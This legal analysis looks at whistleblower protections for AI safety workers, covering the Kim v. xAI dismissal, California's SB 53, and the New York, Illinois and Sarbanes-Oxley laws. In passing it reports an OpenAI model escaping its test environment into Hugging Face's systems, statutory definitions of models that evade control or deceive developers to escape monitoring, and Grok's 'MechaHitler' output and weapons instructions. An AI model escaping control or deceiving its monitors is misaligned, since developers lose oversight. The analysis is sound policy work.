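Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and rose in December to lead its research tools, reporting to Jimmy Ba. That month he complained to Ba and to Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that xAI was putting too few resources into safety. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In the summer he and Hendrycks studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently, and Kim told Ba that it was biased. On 8 July, Grok began praising Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim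 then moved to the safety team full time and proposed stricter tests for biological risks. In August he sent the legal department a written report on discrimination in the model, which Ba also received.

On Friday 12 September 2025, Kim briefed Musk on the project. On the evening of Monday 15 September, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him that the safety project was "not working out", and dismissed him. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected, and Ba had Kim end the call. Hendrycks later told Kim that Ba had kept changing the reason for the dismissal.

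If Kim can prove his account, it is strong evidence of a retaliatory motive. He briefed Musk three days before the dismissal, and shifting explanations are classic evidence of retaliation. The 90-day window starts on 17 June 2025, so it covers the August report and the briefing but not the previous winter's warnings. Kim alleges that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions. xAI could use this to argue that its leadership welcomed the reports, but a company is normally responsible for a dismissal by a manager who has the power to dismiss.

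The witnesses may cause difficulty for both sides. Ba left xAI in February 2026 for the University of Toronto, according to Financial Express, so the company must defend his reasons though he no longer works there. Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president the week before Kim sued, as Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. xAI's lawyers could therefore question Hendrycks's impartiality. Section 1102.5 protects reports to supervisors and to employees with authority to act, and Hendrycks, as an outside adviser, may be neither. But Kim says he also told Ba, Musk and the head of the legal department.

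The weaker part of the case is the link to a violation of law. Kim's lawyers rely on several statutes:

- A federal criminal law, section 842(p) of Title 18, forbids giving people information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that they intend to use it for a violent federal crime. Kim's complaint describes users whose violent intentions xAI "knew or had reason to know", which is looser than the statute. A company that answers millions of questions will rarely know what one user intends.
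- Section 11549.63 of the California Government Code declares that no one should suffer discrimination in the design or use of AI systems and calls for "proactive guardrails". It belongs to a 2024 act concerned mainly with state agencies' own use of generative AI. The words express a policy, and it is hard to see how a private company could violate them.
- California's consumer laws forbid unfair business practices and false claims about a product's qualities. Kim says he believed that xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased.

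The consumer laws look like the most promising of these. They do not require the state to have regulated AI safety, because the possible violation comes from the company's own public claims about its product. xAI would probably reply that Kim complained internally about bias and weapons, not about advertising. Under Ross, he did not have to name the law, but his warnings must have contained enough information for a reasonable person to suspect that customers were being deceived.

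The complaint's most concrete allegation of lawbreaking probably does not help Kim under section 1102.5. He says that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented features of a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid tests required by European Union rules, until Musk intervened. Section 1102.5 covers local, state and federal law, not European law, and Kim does not say he reported the episode to anyone.

Kim brings five claims. Two are for retaliation, under sections 1102.5 and 98.6. The third is the public-policy claim that Tameny established. It rests partly on those Labor Code sections, and that part requires the same proof of a suspected violation. But Kim also bases it on the Government Code's statement about AI. That statement may help Kim more here than under section 1102.5, because a public-policy claim needs a fundamental policy expressed in a statute but not necessarily a breach of that statute.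 In Green, air safety regulations supplied the policy. Kim is asking the court to find one in a general declaration about guardrails, and xAI can object that the declaration is too vague for an employer to know what is forbidden.

The public-policy claim generally requires the employee to prove that the protected conduct was a substantial motivating reason for the dismissal, which is harder than showing that it was a contributing factor. An employee could therefore win under section 1102.5 and lose under Tameny on the same evidence.

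The fourth claim, for unfair competition, adds little to the money an employee can recover. The California Supreme Court held in Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin (2003) that private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under the state's unfair competition law, only the return of what the defendant took from them.

In his fifth claim, Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting, in breach of the implied duty of good faith. In Guz, the court largely ruled out such claims by employees who can be dismissed at will, but it left room for them when an employer uses a dismissal to cheat a worker out of a benefit already earned, such as pay for past work. Unvested equity fits that exception poorly, because the employee still had to complete the service that would earn it. The complaint does not put a value on the shares.

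Kim is suing SpaceX because it bought xAI in February 2026 and, he says, took on its liabilities. He filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing and demanded a jury. News coverage has not reported an answer from the companies or a motion to compel arbitration. xAI, now called SpaceXAI according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, may have arbitration clauses with at least some staff. In its court defense against xAI's trade secrets claims, OpenAI (2025) stated that a former xAI finance employee had filed an arbitration demand over unlawful activity he said he had seen there. But OpenAI is xAI's opponent, and a finance employee's contract may differ from an engineer's.

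SpaceX has tried to enforce such clauses before. *Appeals Court Won't Kick SpaceX Sex Bias Suit To Arbitration* (Elletson, 2025) reported that a California appeal court let a former employee keep her suit in court, where she alleged that her boss forced her into a sexual relationship. Congress's 2022 exception covers such disputes, but nothing in Kim's complaint would bring his case within it.

### New York's wider test

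State whistleblower laws generally protect only reports of illegality, but Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the exception. Section 740 of the New York Labor Law was one of the country's narrowest whistleblower laws until an amendment took effect in January 2022, and it is now one of the broader ones. It protects employees who report an employer's activity, policy or practice that they reasonably believe either breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Before the amendment, an employee had to show an actual violation that also created such a danger.

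Under the second test, an engineer who reports that a model gives working instructions for growing a pathogen need not find a law that forbids it. But the danger must still be "substantial and specific", which excludes many warnings. Federal law has long used the same phrase for government employees. In 2008, a federal appeals court considered how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm was in the case of Teresa Chambers, a police chief who spoke publicly about staff shortages. New York courts need not follow that approach, but under a similar one, a warning about a failed test on a model about to be released would have a much better chance of protection than one based on a general fear of superintelligence.

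New York's law protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, but not to the press. Before going to a public body, an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, with exceptions such as imminent and serious danger. The employer can defend itself by showing that it acted for other reasons, and the statute does not require clear and convincing evidence of those reasons. New York protects more warnings than California, but retaliation is easier to prove in California once a warning qualifies.

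### The invented engineer's email

Section 1102.5 covers the San Francisco engineer's email to a manager, even if the manager already knew about the missing test results or reporting such things was part of the engineer's job. The dismissal came 39 days after the email, well within the 90-day window, which ran until 3 May 2026. On these points the engineer is in a much better position than Green was in 1991.

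The outcome is likely to depend on what the email of 2 February contained. If the engineer wrote only, "These results frighten me and we should not be releasing this model," the email reported a danger, and the company would argue that it had broken no law. If the engineer instead wrote, "Our published report tells customers that the model passed its safety tests, and it failed two of them," a reasonable person could suspect a violation of consumer law, even though the email cited no statute. The facts about the model could be the same in both cases. SB 53 took effect a month before the email and may supply a more direct violation if it applies to the company.

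Suppose the email qualifies and the company says it eliminated the engineer's job to cut costs. Minutes from January that list the job for elimination would be strong evidence for the company, because they predate the warning. A list drawn up on 10 March that names only the engineer from a team of 12 would probably not meet the clear and convincing standard.

If the claim succeeds, the engineer can seek the lost salary and the equity that would have vested had the job continued. Seeking the equity as damages avoids the difficulty with Kim's fifth claim. Section 1102.5 also allows a penalty of up to $10,000 and reasonable attorney's fees. The fees matter more than the penalty, which is trivial beside $1.9 million, and a public-policy claim alone would not normally bring them. The engineer generally has two years from the dismissal, until 13 March 2028, to bring the public-policy claim, and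 three years to seek damages under section 1102.5.

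## What the state AI laws add, and whom they leave out

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report lawbreaking, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 closes part of that gap by adding sections 1107, 1107.1 and 1107.2 to the Labor Code.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, too late for Devin Kim. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill on 12 September 2025, the Friday on which Kim says he briefed Musk. Ba dismissed him the following Monday, two weeks before Governor Newsom signed the bill.

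SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. xAI has probably become a large one too, because SpaceX bought it in February and an owner's revenue counts toward the threshold. Companies rarely publish their computing totals, so an employee of another lab may need the company's own records to prove that the law applies.

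### Which dangers count

Under section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, an employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules. The employee may also report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if the developer has broken no law.

FindLaw's copy of section 1107 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the company's work on a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

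- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for transparency, objected in the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to meet this test. That overstates the difficulty, because the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. The test's numerical thresholds also concern the severity of the harm, not its likelihood. If a safety tester sees a 2% chance that someone will use a model to make a pathogen that kills thousands, the death toll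 easily clears the threshold, and the dispute would be over whether a 2% chance is "material".

Still, the definition leaves out many serious risks. A risk of exactly 50 deaths is too small to count. Hundreds of deaths might not count either if they happened separately, for example if a medical chatbot gave wrong doses to patients in many hospitals. If criminals direct a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the attack falls outside the definition because it has human oversight, however many patients die.

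The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is publicly available in a similar form. A lab could therefore respond to a warning about pathogens by arguing that its model only repeated published research.

When an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, it evaded its developer's control, so an employee who had predicted the escape would have met that part of the definition. But the employee would also have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models could conceivably cause $1 billion in damage, but the employee would have to explain how.

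### Four people who might speak up

The chapter protects only a "covered employee", one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and certain thefts of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk.

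This list determines whose jobs qualify for protection, and a covered employee can warn of a catastrophe before anything happens. San Francisco Public Press misread the list as a limit on what employees may report, and concluded that protection mostly begins only after an injury or death.

It is less clear which jobs qualify. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the laws are likely to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety, and notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. In a lawsuit, the employee's job description and past assignments would matter a great deal.

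SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects employees, not independent contractors. But California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, one of which is that the work lies outside its usual business. A lab that builds models would struggle to prove that about someone who tests them full time for dangerous behaviour, although the law exempts some professional and business-to-business contracts. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, also think a good lawyer could argue that some contractors are covered. Employees of an outside testing firm are in a weaker position because their employer is not a frontier developer. Ganz and Koch report that legislators cut protection for such firms at the last minute, so a lab can still use a confidentiality agreement to keep these firms from warning a regulator.

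An engineer outside the safety team who works on a model's coding skills and comes across an alarming biological test has no protection under the chapter for reporting the danger. However, section 1107.1 preserves every employee's right under section 1102.5 to report a violation of SB 53 itself, so the engineer would be safer reporting a false statement or a missing disclosure.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, suggests that employees can also bring a claim for dismissal in violation of public policy. That claim may fail for employees whom SB 53 leaves out. In Jennings v. Marralle (1994), the California Supreme Court rejected such a claim from a worker who alleged age discrimination, because the state's discrimination statute exempted employers as small as hers. A lab could argue that SB 53 likewise establishes no policy of protecting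 employees outside the safety team.

The chapter does not protect a researcher who goes to a journalist, even when the danger is imminent. A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A report to a company lawyer who is not a covered employee may not qualify, though section 1102.5 would protect a report of lawbreaking to the same lawyer if the lawyer had authority to investigate. The chapter also does not protect an employee who warns the state's Office of Emergency Services about a danger, even though companies must send their own incident reports there. Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI both doubt that a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

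The state AI laws may not protect a safety executive who warns of a smaller harm. The executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had opposed an "adult mode" and raised concerns about child safety. Her position might well have made her a covered employee, but those concerns involve no weapon, autonomous crime or escape from control. Unless she also raised a concern of that kind, she would have to rely on section 1102.5 and identify a law she suspected OpenAI of breaking.

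### How the scope became so narrow

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. An expert panel that Newsom had convened recommended protecting contractors and other third parties too. According to San Francisco Public Press, amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced the broad definition with the present one. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the reasons for the late changes. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft and criticised the final scope.

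Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said labs feared for their trade secrets, and that protecting too many people would let more of them misuse the law against companies. The trade secret argument is weaker because SB 53 protects only reports made to officials or inside the company, and a provision that Counsel Stack reproduces exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Gandhi's concern about unfair claims is stronger, since every additional protected person could bring a retaliation claim that the company must defend against. But someone outside the safety team may be the only person to notice a problem, and the reasonable-cause test already excludes baseless warnings.

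Since 2022, New York's general whistleblower law has protected warnings about safety practices that may be legal, although Wiener said that SB 53 was, as far as he knew, the first law to do so. San Francisco Public Press also cites federal laws for aviation, cars and railways that cover contractors as well as employees. SB 53 extended California's protections for AI safety staff, but it was a narrower version of an established approach.

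### Proof, damages and the anonymous channel

SB 53 uses the same employee-friendly order of proof as section 1102.6. An employee who wins can recover reasonable lawyers' fees, but the chapter gives a winning employer no such right. SB 53 also lets employees ask a court for a temporary order.

However, the employee may not get the 90-day presumption of retaliation. Section 98.6 refers to the chapter of the Labor Code that contains section 1102.5, while SB 53's protections are in a new chapter, 5.1. Section 98.6 also protects employees who exercise their rights more generally, so an employee could argue that it covers SB 53, but the company could plausibly dispute this.

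The chapter also leaves unclear whether employees can recover damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advises employers that covered employees can sue for any harm they suffer. Luskin objects that the law mentions neither back pay nor compensatory or punitive damages. The wording supports Luskin's objection, because section 1105 preserves an employee's right to damages for violations of the older chapter and SB 53 contains no equivalent. Still, section 1107.1 refers to "a civil action brought pursuant to this section" and leaves other remedies intact, so courts have grounds to allow damages.

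A covered employee can get around the problem by bringing a public-policy claim like Tameny's and relying on section 1107.1 for the policy, much as Green relied on air safety rules. That claim clearly allows damages, but the company's motive is harder to prove.

Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2*, a fall in the value of equity is not property damage. This is more naturally read as excluding a fall in a company's share price from the $1 billion threshold than as limiting what a whistleblower can recover, which is how San Francisco Public Press read it. The chapter mentions property damage only in its definitions, so the rule should not stop a dismissed engineer from claiming equity that the dismissal cost them.

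Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must send the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except those whom the report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected by the ban on retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee who uses the channel properly and is then identified by the company could therefore still lack a retaliation claim under the chapter. Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove, because the employee must show that whoever ordered the dismissal knew or suspected who had made the report.

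### The ban on contracts that prevent disclosure

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, or enter into one that prevents a covered employee from reporting lawbreaking under section 1102.5. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing employees risked losing all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. SB 53 would stop a lab from using such an agreement to block a covered employee's report to the Attorney General, but the lab could still restrict public criticism within the limits of other laws.

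None of the three sections mentions arbitration. As Luskin notes, SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, unlike the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

An arbitration clause may discourage employees from reporting a danger, but it does not prevent them, so the contract ban is hard to apply to it. Employees can still call the Attorney General, and OpenAI's agreement expressly leaves them free to report to government agencies. An employee could argue that the clause prevents disclosure in practice, because people are less willing to report if a private arbitrator will decide any later dispute. The chapter's references to a court and a civil action don't help this argument much, since the Supreme Court in CompuCredit found similar language insufficient to rule out arbitration, even in a federal statute.

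If a California court accepted the argument anyway, SB 53 would forbid labs to enter into or enforce arbitration clauses with their safety staff. That would go further than AB 51, which was held preempted by the Federal Arbitration Act even though it left signed clauses enforceable. The Act would almost certainly preempt this reading of SB 53 too.

A narrower use of the ban could survive. If an arbitration agreement forbade the employee to tell anyone, including the Attorney General, about the facts of the dispute, SB 53 would forbid that term, as it would in any kind of contract, so applying the ban would not single out arbitration. A court could strike out the secrecy term and still send the case to an arbitrator.

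No lawsuit under section 1107.1 appears to have become public by December 2026, but a safety employee with an arbitration clause could be pursuing a claim privately.

### What New York removed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not protect employees against retaliation, although its first version did. The bill Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) covered contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers as well as ordinary employees. It protected them if they warned the developer or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of "critical harm", even if the company was obeying the law. An employee who suffered retaliation could receive a civil penalty of up to $10,000. The bill set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, which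 was higher than California's, or $1 billion in damage.

The bill would also have voided contract terms that sought to "waive, preclude, or burden the enforcement of a liability" arising under it. That wording is easier to apply to arbitration clauses than California's "prevents", because an employee can argue that a private hearing burdens enforcement. If the bill had become law, companies would have invoked the Federal Arbitration Act against this provision, probably with success.

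New York's RAISE Act lost its employee protections before the Legislature passed it in June 2025. The print that passed, which the New York State Senate published, had neither the employee section nor the contract ban, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) instead attributes the loss to amendments that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier amendment.

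The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates no right for individuals to sue over violations, but preserves rights under other laws. New York employees must therefore rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which sets no minimum number of casualties. The RAISE Act may still help them indirectly because it forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. From that date, an employee who reports such a statement can use section 740's protection for reports of lawbreaking.

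### What Illinois added

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's protection for covered employees, including the ban on contracts that prevent disclosure and the anonymous reporting channel. California already requires the same monthly updates and quarterly reports for this channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois version as an advance.

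The new Act is weaker than California's on enforcement. It contains no rule on lawyers' fees, no special burden of proof and no provision for court orders against retaliation. It creates no private right to sue, and retaliation is not among the violations that carry civil penalties. A covered employee who had only this Act to rely on would have little basis for a claim before a judge or an arbitrator.

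But the same legislation amended the Illinois Whistleblower Act, a general law under which employees can sue for damages. Employers may not retaliate against any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI Act, whether or not the employee works on safety. The new subsection does not specify who must receive the disclosure, unlike neighbouring provisions, which cover disclosures to agencies and supervisors. Read literally, it would protect an Illinois employee who told a journalist that a lab had published a false safety report, though a court might hesitate to read it that broadly.

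The Whistleblower Act also protects good-faith reports to a supervisor or agency about a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public, with no minimum number of casualties. Illinois is therefore an exception, along with New York, to the rule that state laws protect only reports of illegality, although Sayidali and colleagues suggested that New York was the only one. An engineer who warns of a danger that might kill ten people has more protection in Illinois than in California.

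Neither the Illinois Act nor its amendment to the Whistleblower Act mentions arbitration.

### The invented engineer under SB 53

The San Francisco engineer sent the email on 2 February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. If the lab has never used enough computing power to count as a frontier developer, the law does not apply, and the engineer has to rely on section 1102.5 and other statutes.

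Suppose the lab qualifies and earned $800 million in 2025. It would then be a large frontier developer, which must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results, when it releases a new model. If the missing tests showed that the model could guide someone through making a biological weapon, leaving them out may violate SB 53. Section 1102.5 would then protect the engineer's report to a manager, even if the engineer worked on an unrelated product. If the lab earned only $200 million, it would have no duty to publish those results, but it still could not make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The engineer would have to show reason to suspect that the lab's report misled readers, and the lab would have a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

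SB 53 matters most if the engineer's email said only, "These results frighten me and we should not be releasing this model." Section 1102.5 was unlikely to protect that email, because it reported no violation. An engineer covered by SB 53 could now argue that it reported a catastrophic danger, if the manager could tell which results the engineer meant. SB 53 would still not protect the same email from an engineer on the advertising team.

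Protection also depends on what the tests showed. If they showed that the model helped fraudsters steal from bank customers, with expected losses of $200 million, the danger would fall below the threshold, and it would probably be excluded anyway because the fraudsters directed the model. Even an engineer covered by the state AI laws would then have to rely on the consumer laws.

If the claim succeeds, the engineer can recover the $1.9 million in lost pay and equity through section 1102.5 or a public-policy claim, whatever a court decides about damages under SB 53. But the engineer's contract requires arbitration of any dispute over the dismissal, and SB 53 offers no defence if the lab asks a judge to enforce that requirement. In the variant where the lab is listed on a stock exchange, the engineer can look for a defence in federal law.

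## Federal claims that cannot be forced into arbitration

If the invented lab's shares trade on a stock exchange, the engineer may have a claim under the retaliation provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), section 1514A of Title 18, that the lab cannot force into arbitration. The provision did not originally mention arbitration, so courts often sent claims under it to arbitrators. Subsection (e) now bars employers from forcing these claims into arbitration. Congress added it in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

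*Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, published by OSHA, the Labor Department agency that investigates SOX complaints, reproduces the text of section 1514A. Under subsection (e), no agreement or condition of employment can waive the rights in that section. An arbitration agreement signed before the dispute is not "valid or enforceable" if it "requires arbitration of a dispute arising under this section". An employee may still agree to arbitrate after the dispute has begun.

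The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) expressly bars forced arbitration of its whistleblower claims, and that explicit wording matters. Another federal statute protects employees of government contractors who report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety connected with a federal contract. It fits an AI safety warning better than SOX does, and several large labs sell their models to federal agencies. The contractor statute also forbids waivers of its rights, but it does not mention arbitration. For that reason, in Robertson v. Intratek Computer (2020), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, sent a claim under it to an arbitrator.

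### Which AI companies SOX covers

Section 1514A applies to companies with securities registered under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which includes every company listed on an American exchange. It also applies to companies that must file reports under section 15(d), for example because they have sold bonds to the public. Since 2010 it has expressly covered subsidiaries whose finances appear in a listed parent's consolidated accounts. SOX therefore protects Meta's AI researchers and the American staff of Alphabet's Google DeepMind. Courts have generally refused to apply the section to people who work abroad, so DeepMind's London staff must rely on British law.

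Two more AI developers came under the section in 2026. One was xAI, whose parent company, SpaceX, began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June (WXXI News, *SpaceX stock lifts off, rising above its IPO price*, 2026). The other was Anthropic, which began trading there on 19 November (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

OpenAI remains private. It had filed paperwork towards a listing by June, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reported that it does not plan to go public until 2027. Microsoft, which is listed, owns a large stake in OpenAI but has not consolidated its accounts, so the rule on subsidiaries does not help OpenAI's staff. The exclusion for SOX claims in OpenAI's arbitration agreement will have little practical use until the company lists.

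The section also protects some employees of private companies, because it forbids retaliation by a listed company's contractors. In Lawson v. FMR (2014), two people sued the private firms that advised and managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds filed reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but had no employees. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the section protects a contractor's employees as well as those of the listed company. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that this reading could let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a listed company.

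An engineer at a private AI lab might try to use Lawson because the lab supplies a listed customer. That would probably fail if the complaint was about the lab's own conduct. Later in 2014, in Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research, a federal judge in Pennsylvania rejected a claim by a man who said his private employer had overbilled a listed drug company. The listed company was the alleged victim of the fraud, and the judge read Lawson as concerned with frauds that contractors help listed companies commit.

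### A dismissal before the listing

The section forbids a company "with a class of securities registered" to dismiss an employee for a protected report. This most naturally means that the company must have registered securities when it dismisses the employee. Devin Kim lost his job at xAI in September 2025, nine months before SpaceX listed, which probably explains why he brought all five of his claims under California law.

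A company that has applied to list but has not yet listed probably falls outside the section too. The general definition of an "issuer" in SOX, which many of its accounting rules use, includes a company whose registration statement is on file but not yet effective. Congress did not use that definition in section 1514A. An OpenAI employee dismissed while the company was preparing to list would therefore probably have no SOX claim, although a safety problem might matter most to investors then.

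The harder case is an employee who reports a problem while the company is private and is dismissed after it lists. Section 1514A does not require the company to have been listed when the employee made the report. The laws against wire fraud and securities fraud also apply to private companies, which can deceive their investors in a funding round. If an employee warned in October that a lab was misleading its investors, and the lab listed in November and dismissed the employee in December, the employee would have a good argument for protection.

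An arbitration clause signed before the listing should not defeat the claim either. After 2010, courts disagreed about whether subsection (e) applied to clauses that predated it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* (2014) collects the decisions, most of which enforced the older clauses because the parties had relied on the earlier law. A lab that wrote its contracts in 2023 cannot make that argument, because subsection (e) had been law for 13 years.

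### When a safety warning is a report of fraud

SOX protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a violation of an SEC rule, or a violation of another federal law on fraud against shareholders. They may report it to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. In Tides v. Boeing (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that a report to a newspaper does not qualify.

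Attaullah Baig's lawsuit against Meta is the closest case to an AI safety dispute so far, although it concerns security. Baig joined Meta's WhatsApp in 2021 and led work on its cybersecurity. He says a test showed that about 1,500 engineers could copy users' personal data without leaving a trace (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*). In October 2022 he told senior managers about six failures, including that about 100,000 users a day were losing control of their accounts. He alleges two years of retaliation, including lower performance ratings, which Meta denies. He eventually wrote to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about violations of SEC rules and of a privacy order that Meta had accepted from the Federal Trade Commission.

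Baig complained to OSHA before and after Meta dismissed him, and sued in September 2025. SOX lets an employee take a complaint to a federal court if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, Meta says the department had dismissed the complaint. Baig says the department had made no final decision.

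The case stayed in court, but on 23 March 2026 Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed it and allowed Baig to try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reported that she found he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules, or alleged facts that matched the elements of securities or wire fraud. She also concluded that his security reports did not relate to the internal accounting controls that listed companies must keep, according to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*. In 2024, another federal judge took a similarly narrow view of accounting controls when dismissing most of the SEC's lawsuit against the software company SolarWinds over a major hack.

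Baig rewrote his complaint, and in September Beeler accepted that his reports of SEC violations could be protected, though she cut other parts of the suit (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). Meta then argued that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation did not know about those reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*). On 27 November Beeler ruled that Meta and three executives must face the claim, finding that Baig had plausibly alleged that they knew about his reports or suspected them (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*). It took Baig nearly 15 months to get this ruling, and Beeler has not decided whether his allegations are true.

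The version of Baig's case that survived alleges that Meta misled investors about its privacy programme. Poor security alone was not enough. An AI lab employee will likewise need more than evidence of poor safety, because no SEC rule requires a company to publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The claim will need a difference between what the company knew and what it told people it wanted to invest.

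### The invented engineer at a listed lab

Suppose the engineer's lab had been publicly listed for years before it dismissed the engineer on 13 March 2026. If the email said only that the results were frightening, SOX would not protect it because it reported no deception, although SB 53 might. If the email said the lab had told customers the model passed tests it had failed, it described a deception, and there are two ways to argue that it reported fraud.

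The engineer could argue that the lab was deceiving investors. The Ninth Circuit does not require an employee to prove fraud, but the employee's theory must "approximate the basic elements" of it. Broadly, the company must have made a false or misleading statement, knowingly or recklessly, about something a reasonable investor would consider important. If the lab had told shareholders that it expected the model to bring in $3 billion of next year's $20 billion revenue, and the failed tests were likely to delay the release, the lab's failure to mention the tests would matter to them. If the model earned only $20 million a year, the lab could plausibly say that no investor would care.

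The lab could also argue that it had only stayed silent. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the SEC's main rule against misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A report would be false if it claimed the model had passed its safety tests when it had failed two of them. But if the report described only some of the tests and did not claim to be complete, leaving out the others might be lawful.

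The alternative is wire fraud, using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money by deception. This is probably the better argument for the engineer, because the email mentioned customers and not investors. In Lockheed Martin v. Administrative Review Board (2013), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that SOX protects reports of mail and wire fraud even when the fraud does not involve shareholders. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to win a contract can be fraud even if the liar does not intend the customer to lose money. A bank that paid for a model because the lab said it had passed its safety tests could therefore be a victim even if the model worked well. The argument would be much weaker if the lab gave the model away or customers never saw the report.

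The engineer must also have believed at the time that the lab was deceiving someone. The lab's lawyers would ask what the engineer knew about its statements to investors and customers, and the claim would be vulnerable if a lawyer had put it together after the dismissal. An engineer who still works at a listed lab can reduce this risk by reading the relevant part of the annual report before writing the email and quoting in it the sentence that the test results contradict.

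If the email qualifies, the rules of proof are as favourable to the employee as California's, with the same "contributing factor" test and the same heavy burden on the employer. In Murray v. UBS Securities (2024), the Supreme Court held that the employee need not prove a retaliatory motive. It is less clear how much the report must have contributed to the dismissal, and in late 2025 the Court declined a whistleblower's request to define "contributing factor" (Mealey's, *High Court Denies Petition On Meaning Of 'Contributing Factor' In SOX Provision*, 2025).

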